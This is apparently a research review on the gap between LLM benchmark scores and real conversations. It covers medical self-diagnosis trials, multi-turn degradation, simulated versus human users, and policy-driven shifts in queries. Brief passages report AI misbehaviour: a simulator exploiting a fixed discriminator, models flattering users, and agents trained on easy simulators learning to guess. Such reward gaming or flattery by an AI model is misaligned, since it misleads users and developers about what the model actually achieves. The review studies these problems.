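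Participants lost at least another 34 points, on average, between the conversation and the final answer. The table implies that P(right | M) was at most about one half, meaning that roughly half or more of the participants whose model mentioned a relevant condition gave no relevant condition in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

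The scoring may explain part of the gap between participants with a model and the models alone. It accepted any answer that included one relevant condition and did not penalise wrong ones. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who had a model. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants with a model were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

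Users with some medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. A medical student knows which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits them, so both P(M) and P(right | M) should be higher. But the cases and the task also differed from those in the Oxford study. Nor does expertise guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

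### One instruction spread over several turns

People also tend to supply information in pieces, as they remember it or as the assistant asks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by splitting complete instructions into fragments called shards. In one example, a school problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Other shards give his speed, his target and the melting rate.

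GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. Once the assistant has learned how fast the boy makes snowballs and how many he wants, it may answer that he needs three hours. When the next turn reveals that some snowballs melt, the assistant has to abandon that answer, because only 12 snowballs an hour survive and the boy actually needs five hours.

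The team tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.4% to 68.1% on code and from 97.8% to 36.3% on choosing the right software commands. Putting all the pieces of the instruction into a single prompt preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

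Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistaken attempts.

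Further experiments point to the earlier replies as a cause. In one, the simulated user restated every requirement in a final message, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. The same list in a fresh conversation gave 90.9%. GPT-4o had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues add that warning the model to expect an incomplete, multi-turn conversation improved performance by only about 1%.

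Laban and colleagues think the losses are probably larger with real users than in their simulation. Their scoring credited the model's best attempt and ended the conversation as soon as one was right, but a real user doesn't know which attempt is right. She may also change her mind or never mention a crucial detail, whereas the simulated user always had every detail available. However, many real requests don't need to be put together from several messages. When the team had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document a few sentences at a time, performance did not drop, because each new piece left the earlier translation intact.

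Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the original diagnosis and attribute the failures to miscommunication between user and model about what the user means, rather than to a lack of ability in the models. The same models succeed when they get the whole request at once, which supports their claim about ability. But handling an incomplete request badly is still a fault in a conversational assistant, whatever the cause.

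The fault also seems to respond to training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back their answer in the middle turns and, at the final turn, to answer as they would if given the complete instruction. It reports that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. In a real conversation, however, nobody announces which piece of information is the last, and an assistant that waits too long will annoy a user who has nothing more to add.

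### Starting again in a new conversation

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to put all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it. Many people who write stories with a chatbot already do something similar. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests from WildChat, sent to models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and o1-mini. A user might ask for a scene with one pair of characters, then send almost the same prompt with a different character or a new plot turn.

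To find these revisions, the team grouped prompts that shared much of their wording and linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt in its group, called its parent. For 94.2% of prompts with a parent, the parent was in another conversation. A researcher looking at one conversation at a time would miss nearly all of these revisions and count an evening's work on one story as several unrelated requests.

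The finding that people make 94.2% of revisions by starting again covers only edited versions of a whole prompt. Deshmukh and colleagues left out requests inside a chat, such as "make it about a cat". Someone continuing a chat has little reason to send the whole prompt again, so the method is biased towards fresh starts. Some linked prompts may also come from different people, because the team treated similar prompts from different internet addresses as the work of one user. However, two annotators checked 100 pairs of prompts and agreed with the grouping every time, so the prompts at least appear to be versions of one another.

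The logs don't record why people started again. Some may have been unhappy with the story, and others may have wanted another version. Either way, the new conversation begins with a complete prompt and none of the old replies, the conditions under which the models in Laban's experiment did best. The simulated users in that experiment could not start over, so the 39% drop may overstate the harm for people who do, although there are also reasons to think the figure is too low.

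### Whether stronger models close the gap

A stronger model can give people better results than a weaker one and still fall well short of its own test score. Suppose one model scores 90% on complete instructions and another scores 70%, and each loses a third of its score in conversation. They would then score 60% and about 47%. The stronger model loses 30 points and the weaker one about 23, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to about 13.

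Laban and colleagues' 2025 results come close to this pattern. When the instruction was split, Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its performance and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss had fallen from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

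The improvement may be smaller than it looks. According to The Decoder, the new loss is measured against performance with the shards in a single prompt, whereas the 39% was measured against performance with the original instruction. Against the single prompt, the 2025 loss would have been roughly 36%. The programming results still suggest that developers can reduce the problem where they work on it.

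Other tests from 2026 also show the stronger model's lead shrinking. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which gave models retrieved documents, Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on complete questions but had essentially no lead when questions were given in pieces. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on a 100-point scale and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead narrowed from 17.0 points to 8.8. Part of the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder than first questions.

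A similar problem affects *ToolTurns* (2026), in which agents use software tools to handle a request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini started at 57.6% and lost only 2.1 points. The paper warns that its model judge had no access to earlier tool results, so it may have marked some sound answers as unsupported. Even if the scores are accurate, Opus 4.8 still led by about 13 points on the second follow-up.

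Rankings from single-turn tests can also carry over fairly well to longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for undesirable conduct, such as flattering the user, by having them reply at each turn of real conversations. The models' rankings on opening messages and in longer conversations had a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 were large exceptions, falling from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th in conversation. The test measured conduct rather than accuracy, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so no model could influence what the person said next.

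*ChatBench* and the Oxford experiment, the two studies that compared people using a model with the model alone, used models released in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. A better model could raise P(M) by asking about symptoms the patient forgot to mention. To raise P(right | M), it would also have to help the patient recognise the right suggestion, for instance by offering fewer possibilities and explaining how to tell them apart. Benchmarks and tests with split instructions don't measure whether a model does this, because a program, rather than a person, identifies the right answer in both.

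## Simulated users and how far they resemble people

Many tests of multi-turn conversation, including the one by Laban and colleagues, use a simulator instead of a real user. Developers do this mainly because people are slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each conversation in which a chatbot tutored a paid participant in mathematics cost $5.33, compared with about $0.09 for a simulated one. A simulator can also have the same conversations with every new version of an assistant, and supply the huge number of conversations needed to train one.

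Simulators write the user's messages and often judge the result afterwards, for instance by rating how helpful the assistant was. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. The default simulator in *AutoSim* (2026), which plays people searching for information, largely agreed with assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, about which passages were relevant, but its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users.

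Tau-bench, one of the best-known tests with simulated users, has 165 tasks about customers of an airline or an online shop. The simulator receives a description of the customer and what she wants. The agent receives the company's policies, along with tools for reading and changing the company's records. At the end, a program checks whether the records match the expected result.

### A comparison with 451 people

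In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US residents through Prolific to play the customers in tau-bench, in chats with an agent running on GPT-5.2. ("Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the difference between simulation and reality.) Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, so any systematic difference in the results should come from the user.

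The team compared behaviour on four dimensions:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much detail the user gives and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- error reaction, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension combines several measures, and each measure is scored with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

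Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical values score 100. Only the ratio matters. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67 whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 40% and 20%, so a rare habit can affect the score as much as a common one.

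A fifth component, the expected calibration error (ECE), compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human users. The team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute difference in success rates at each level, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks:

ECE = Σ (tasks at level b / all tasks) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|.

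Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 80% of the easy tasks with simulated users and 70% with people. It solves 30% of the hard tasks with simulated users and 50% with people. The overall rates, 55% and 60%, differ by only 5 percentage points. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, because it averages the absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

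The last component compares the ratings that simulators and people gave in a survey about the agent. The User-Sim Index (USI) is the plain average of all six components, with the ECE converted to 100 × (1 − ECE).

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | ECE (lower is better) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
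| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The gap was widest in communication style, where no simulator scored above 60.8. Stronger models were not reliably more lifelike. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

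The index averages qualities that don't always go together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved quite unlike the participants, yet its ECE was as low as the ECE between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved more like the participants but had a worse ECE than most simulators. The separate components are therefore more useful than the total, because a developer who wants to predict success rates might choose a different simulator than a developer who wants realistic messages.

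### How simulated customers differ

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%. The four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation all produced lower rates. This doesn't necessarily make them more realistic, since Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions.

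People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators did. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It needed three turns, while the participant needed eight.

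Simulators also tend to give details sooner. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This is a difference of degree, and several simulators scored above 80 for information pattern.

The evidence on how simulators react to mistakes is weaker. In one airline task, the agent was looking at the wrong reservation. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to the other reservation anyway. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, but the researchers measured this by counting certain words in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The claim that simulators don't push back on errors therefore rests partly on examples the researchers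 picked as illustrations.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". They measured behaviour and success rates, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which made the tasks easier. Early, complete information plausibly helps, since Kim and colleagues found that removing one detail from bug reports lowered coding agents' scores. Simulators may also do better because they follow the customer's instructions more accurately than people do.

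*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller overall difference on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. It overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks (60% against 39.0%). Part of this pattern is probably chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each, and some tasks with no successes would have looked easier in another five runs.

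### When the simulator judges the result

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators rated the agent's manner more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on these ratings would overestimate how much customers enjoyed the conversation.

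The program that checks the records also disagreed with the participants. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check misses much of what users care about.

A rude or long-winded agent can still make the right change, and the customer is better placed than the program to judge how the conversation went. But the customer can be mistaken about whether the agent succeeded. If an agent tells her that it has arranged a refund when it has refunded the wrong item, the program is better placed to catch the error.

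### Why judging one conversation at a time isn't enough

A common way to test a simulator is to show someone a conversation and ask whether the user seems real. This can catch obviously artificial users, but a simulator can pass every such test and still represent the population of real users badly.

Suppose 30% of real customers are terse and the rest write full explanations. An agent fails with 40% of the terse customers and 10% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. A simulator that always plays a customer who explains everything would predict a failure rate of 10%, even though each conversation could look real, because many customers do write like that. This is a covariate shift, and it can be detected only by comparing the whole set of simulated conversations with the whole set of real ones.

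Comparing averages can miss differences between simulated and real users. If half of real users are very polite and half are curt, a simulator that is always moderately polite could match the average without resembling either group.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used a framework called realsim to compare whole sets of real and simulated conversations. They took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in 16 domains ranging from computer hardware to mental health, and had simulators attempt the same tasks. They labelled both sets on eight dimensions, including the user's intentions, feedback, emotions, knowledge and spelling or grammar errors, and compared how often each label occurred.

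Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as "a human user". The simulated users also revealed more about themselves and generally gave much more positive feedback. GPT-4o-mini's feedback differed from that of real users by 45 points on a scale from 0 (the same mix of labels) to 100 (no overlap). Some differences depended on the domain. For example, real people applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one. A test built on the simulated conversations would therefore measure how well an assistant gives advice rather than how well it writes or edits documents.

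Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, look for types of user instead of comparing one trait at a time. They gave 24 simulators the goals from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. A simulator misses a behaviour when the group contains a large share of the real conversations but a small share of the simulated ones, and invents a behaviour when the reverse is true.

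The paper's main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, counts both kinds of failure and is zero when P and Q are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. On coding, it mostly missed terse, authoritative users and invented users who were full of thanks and greetings.

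Unlike Zhou and colleagues, neither study had its real and simulated users talk to the same assistant. The real users in the logs talked to assistants from 2023 and later, while the simulated ones talked to GPT-4o-mini in one study and a 2026 Qwen model in the other. If the newer assistant gave better answers, that may explain some of the simulated users' extra gratitude.

A simulator can also represent some groups of people better than others. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. A developer who saw only the simulated results would not have known that the agent served the Black speakers worse.

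### Are paid participants any more realistic?

The participants in these studies aren't real customers either. They are paid to play a part and have no refund at stake, and some may type three words just to finish quickly. The 92.7 on the User-Sim Index shows that groups of paid participants resemble one another, but not that they resemble customers with a real problem, such as a lost suitcase.

The objection is serious for the success rates. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Participants sometimes misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Real customers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to misunderstand what they want. The 63.6% success rate with people may therefore be lower than it would be with real customers,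 in which case the comparison exaggerates how easy the simulators are for the assistant.

Other features of the studies could have the opposite effect. A customer with her own money at stake may be angrier and harder to help than someone paid to imagine being in that position. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations that GPT-5 classified as poor role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so it may have removed some genuine but messier behaviour.

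The objection matters much less for the findings about style. The people in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were not following a script, and they too were generally terser and less appreciative than simulators. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, so their agreement about style is fairly strong evidence. The size of the effect on an agent's success rate is much less certain, because only the role-playing studies measured it.

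### Using simulators to compare assistants

A simulator that makes every assistant look better by the same amount would still rank them correctly. This is why the more favourable results of Dou and colleagues don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues.

Researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used nine language models to solve a mathematics problem or write a document. The workers chose their own problems and topics, which reduces the role-playing problem, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. The researchers averaged each model's ratings for each difficulty level or document type, then measured the correlation between the simulated and human rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

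With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the particular user, including traits such as message length and feedback style. This is good enough to find large differences between assistants at about 2% of the cost.

It is less clear whether the method can tell two good assistants apart. For documents, people gave all the models similar ratings except two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, so much of that correlation may come from recognising the two weakest. The researchers also checked the simulator against the same conversations that the profiles came from, so it might do worse with users it had no record of.

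Rankings of agents also depend on keeping the simulator fixed. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a difference between agents.

Using several simulators helps, but perhaps only to a limited extent. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same family, so they may share the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

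### Making simulators more realistic

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person, but general instructions have worked badly. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. As intended, the share of its messages that were polite fell, from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In the study by Liu and colleagues, giving GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task more than tripled the length of its conversations, to 2,102 words. The detailed profiles in *SimulatorArena* probably worked better because they described how an actual person had written.

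Mixing simulators can modestly reduce their divergence from real users. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two simulators that behaved alike didn't help.

A more thorough method is to train a model on conversation logs with the roles reversed, so that it learns to predict the user's next message. UserLM-8B, trained this way on WildChat, was generally the closest to real users in the realsim comparison. On tau-bench it scored only 62.0 and sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Simulators are also affected by distribution shift, since the realsim conversations came partly from WildChat, while tau-bench requires the simulator to follow a detailed script about an unfamiliar situation.

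Training a simulator to sound natural can also make it less convincing. One approach uses a discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones, and rewards the simulator when the discriminator mistakes it for a real user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that if the discriminator is trained only once, the simulator learns to exploit its flaws and becomes easier to recognise as simulated. Retraining the discriminator repeatedly prevented this. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, scored 46.2%, compared with 14.1% for the previous best simulator, but it still fell short of real conversations by about as much as it had improved.

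Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator to be difficult. They started with human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent each message. They then rewarded the model for showing 13 kinds of realistic behaviour at suitable moments, such as withholding its criteria, gradually changing its demands or failing to answer a clarifying question. On a test of how closely simulated conversations match human ones, the simulator scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

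Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on tau-bench with 63.6% of real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by three leading models. This would be a larger gap than Zhou and colleagues found, but 63.6% is the same figure Zhou and colleagues measured for real users with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap comes from testing the simulated users with a better agent.

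### What an agent learns from simulated users

Unrealistic simulators could do more harm in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose simulated customers always give the right order number at the start. Checking which order the customer means before changing it then takes an extra turn and earns no extra reward, so the agent has no reason to learn to check. It may then guess when a real customer gives only her name. Similarly, if the simulator stays polite and gives high ratings after a mistake, the agent has little reason to avoid that mistake.

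This argument is an inference from how training works. Zhou and colleagues, Seshadri and colleagues, and the two studies of real logs all used fixed assistants, so they didn't measure what an agent learns. Some evidence suggests that the simulator's habits matter. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a method that rewrites precise requests as vague ones for training. An agent trained this way learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to.

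Phan and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training two versions of an agent with the same method, one against GPT-5.5 and the other against their own simulator. They then evaluated both with nine other simulators, and the version trained with their simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The choice of simulator changed what the agent learned, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar simulated users. But the evaluation had no human users, and the nine simulators may behave alike in ways that people don't.

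Showing that a better simulator makes a better assistant requires having people use the trained assistants. According to Phan and colleagues, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested such assistants with 283 participants, keeping the training procedure the same and changing only the simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which reviews research on training assistants with simulators, reports a finding that simulators fine-tuned to act as users produce better assistants than models only prompted to do so.

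## How changes in law and policy alter what users ask

A user simulator trained on last year's conversation logs imitates last year's questions, and people's questions depend partly on what their government is doing. A change in law or policy can alter those questions in at least four ways. A new rule can give people more to ask about. A government can withdraw a service, leading people to take the same task to an assistant. A benefit can lapse and leave people looking for alternatives. A law can also restrict assistants themselves, which removes some uses and sends some users elsewhere.

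All four produce covariate shift. The same laws often change the right answers too, but showing that requires separate evidence. All four are plausible, but there is little good evidence of how large any of them is. Most published figures either cover only one date or compare two dates without allowing for the rapid growth of assistants.

### New deductions in the 2025 US tax act

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 created US income-tax deductions for tips and overtime pay, which workers could first claim on the returns they filed in early 2026. The change gave waiters a new reason to ask about deducting their tips. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026), the tax professor Caroline Bruckner gives "What is the no tax on tips deduction?" as an example of a reasonable question for a chatbot.

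GovTech's *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (2026) reports the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. OpenAI said that ChatGPT received four times as many tax-related queries in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025. The act became law between those two quarters, but ChatGPT also grew over that year, and the figure isn't adjusted for that growth. The share of queries about tax would have risen by only a third if ChatGPT's total traffic tripled, and not at all if it quadrupled.

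OpenAI also listed the main themes in these queries, which were earnings and withholdings (a third of queries), forms and tax software (30%), and investments and retirement (10%). The first group may include questions about tips and overtime, but the figures don't count them separately. The share of tax queries that mention tips or overtime in each of the two quarters would be more useful.

The most widely quoted figure is that 26% of people used AI for their tax returns in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. It comes from a poll of 1,010 full-time employees in Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026), a page that also advertises Adobe's own AI assistant. CBS News reported that 26% of people "are now using" AI to file, but Adobe's page mixes people who had used AI with people who planned to. Freelancers and other self-employed workers made up 40% of the sample, but this can't explain the rise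 because the figure more than doubled in both groups, from 9% to 22% among ordinary employees and from 13% to 31% among the self-employed.

Other polls give a less dramatic picture. MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist* describes a late-February survey of 2,001 people by the software company Qlik. Only 11% of those who had to file said they had used AI for tax help or planned to, less than half of Adobe's figure. Among people aged 18 to 24, use rose from 17% to 23%. *Most Taxpayers Trust Tax Pros Over AI for Tax Preparation, Survey Finds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in a poll for the software company Invoice Home, the share of filers who would consider AI over a tax professional fell from 43% to 37%. The polls may not conflict, since someone can ask a chatbot what a deduction means and still pay an accountant.

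The use of AI for tax questions probably rose, but none of these figures shows that the new law caused it. The most relevant figures come from Adobe's poll, in which 28% of respondents expected trouble understanding new tax laws and 12% named ChatGPT among the sources they used to stay informed. Without the same figures for a year in which the law hardly changed, it is impossible to say how much of this is normal.

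### The end of Direct File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, eliminated Direct File, its free online filing tool. Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the Treasury Department, told CBS News that people were turning to language models because the government had pulled back on an app it had already built. Her opinion is informed, though the article gives no usage data to support it. OpenAI found that 30% of tax queries concerned forms and software, which would fit her explanation, but many people also needed help with forms while Direct File existed.

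Her claim would be fairly easy to test, because Direct File had been open to residents of only some states. Suppose that questions about how to file grew 3.5-fold in those states and 3.2-fold in the others. The new federal deductions and the general growth of ChatGPT affected both groups, so the extra growth of about 9% in the Direct File states would be a rough estimate of the effect of losing the tool. If only a few taxpayers in those states had used Direct File, the effect might be too small to detect.

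### The lapse of health-insurance subsidies

At the end of 2025, the US government let enhanced Affordable Care Act health insurance subsidies expire. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users send 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparing plans, disputing bills and checking eligibility. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* called this a "surge" that came after the subsidies expired.

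OpenAI's figure can't show a surge because there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and the company didn't say which weeks it covers. The timing also makes the claim unlikely. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* published the figures on 5 January, only days after the subsidies lapsed, when the lapse could hardly have affected a typical weekly total. Only one analysis in OpenAI's report has a stated period. It looks at messages from places far from a hospital over four weeks in late 2025, before the lapse. Axios suggested only that the end of the subsidies "could accelerate" the use of chatbots for health advice.

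Even a complete weekly series would be hard to interpret. Americans who buy their own insurance choose next year's plan during an enrolment period each winter, so questions about plans should rise then every year. They also see the new prices before the old subsidies end, so many would ask in November rather than January. A useful analysis would compare the rise that winter with the rise in earlier winters, each measured as a share of all messages.

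The lapse might even reduce the number of messages about insurance, because people who drop their insurance have no claims to dispute. They may instead ask whether a symptom can wait, or what a clinic charges uninsured patients. A developer who counted only messages about insurance would miss this change, although these users may rely on the assistant more than before.

### Laws that restrict assistants

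China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. According to Just Security, the measures exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools.

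*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the requirements. For example, providers may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

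Rules like these should reduce emotional conversations on companion services, but users may still want them. Someone who used to talk to a companion every evening might turn to a general assistant that the measures exempt. That assistant would then have more lonely or distressed users than its developer had tested for, even though the rules for it had not changed. Confirming this would require usage data from both kinds of service before and after 15 July.

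Researchers have studied an older restriction in more detail. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Because programmers record much of their work publicly on GitHub, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in countries that still had access.

The first analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared within weeks and reported that output fell by around 50% for two working days. It measured output as the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new software release. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change. A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more people and reached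 a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then studied a much longer period.

| Analysis | GitHub users | Compared Italy with | Period studied after the ban began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 5 working days | Releases fell by about half for two days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No clear change in experienced programmers' overall output; less experienced ones produced more |
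| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks, including 4 after the ban | Productivity was 6.4% lower without ChatGPT |

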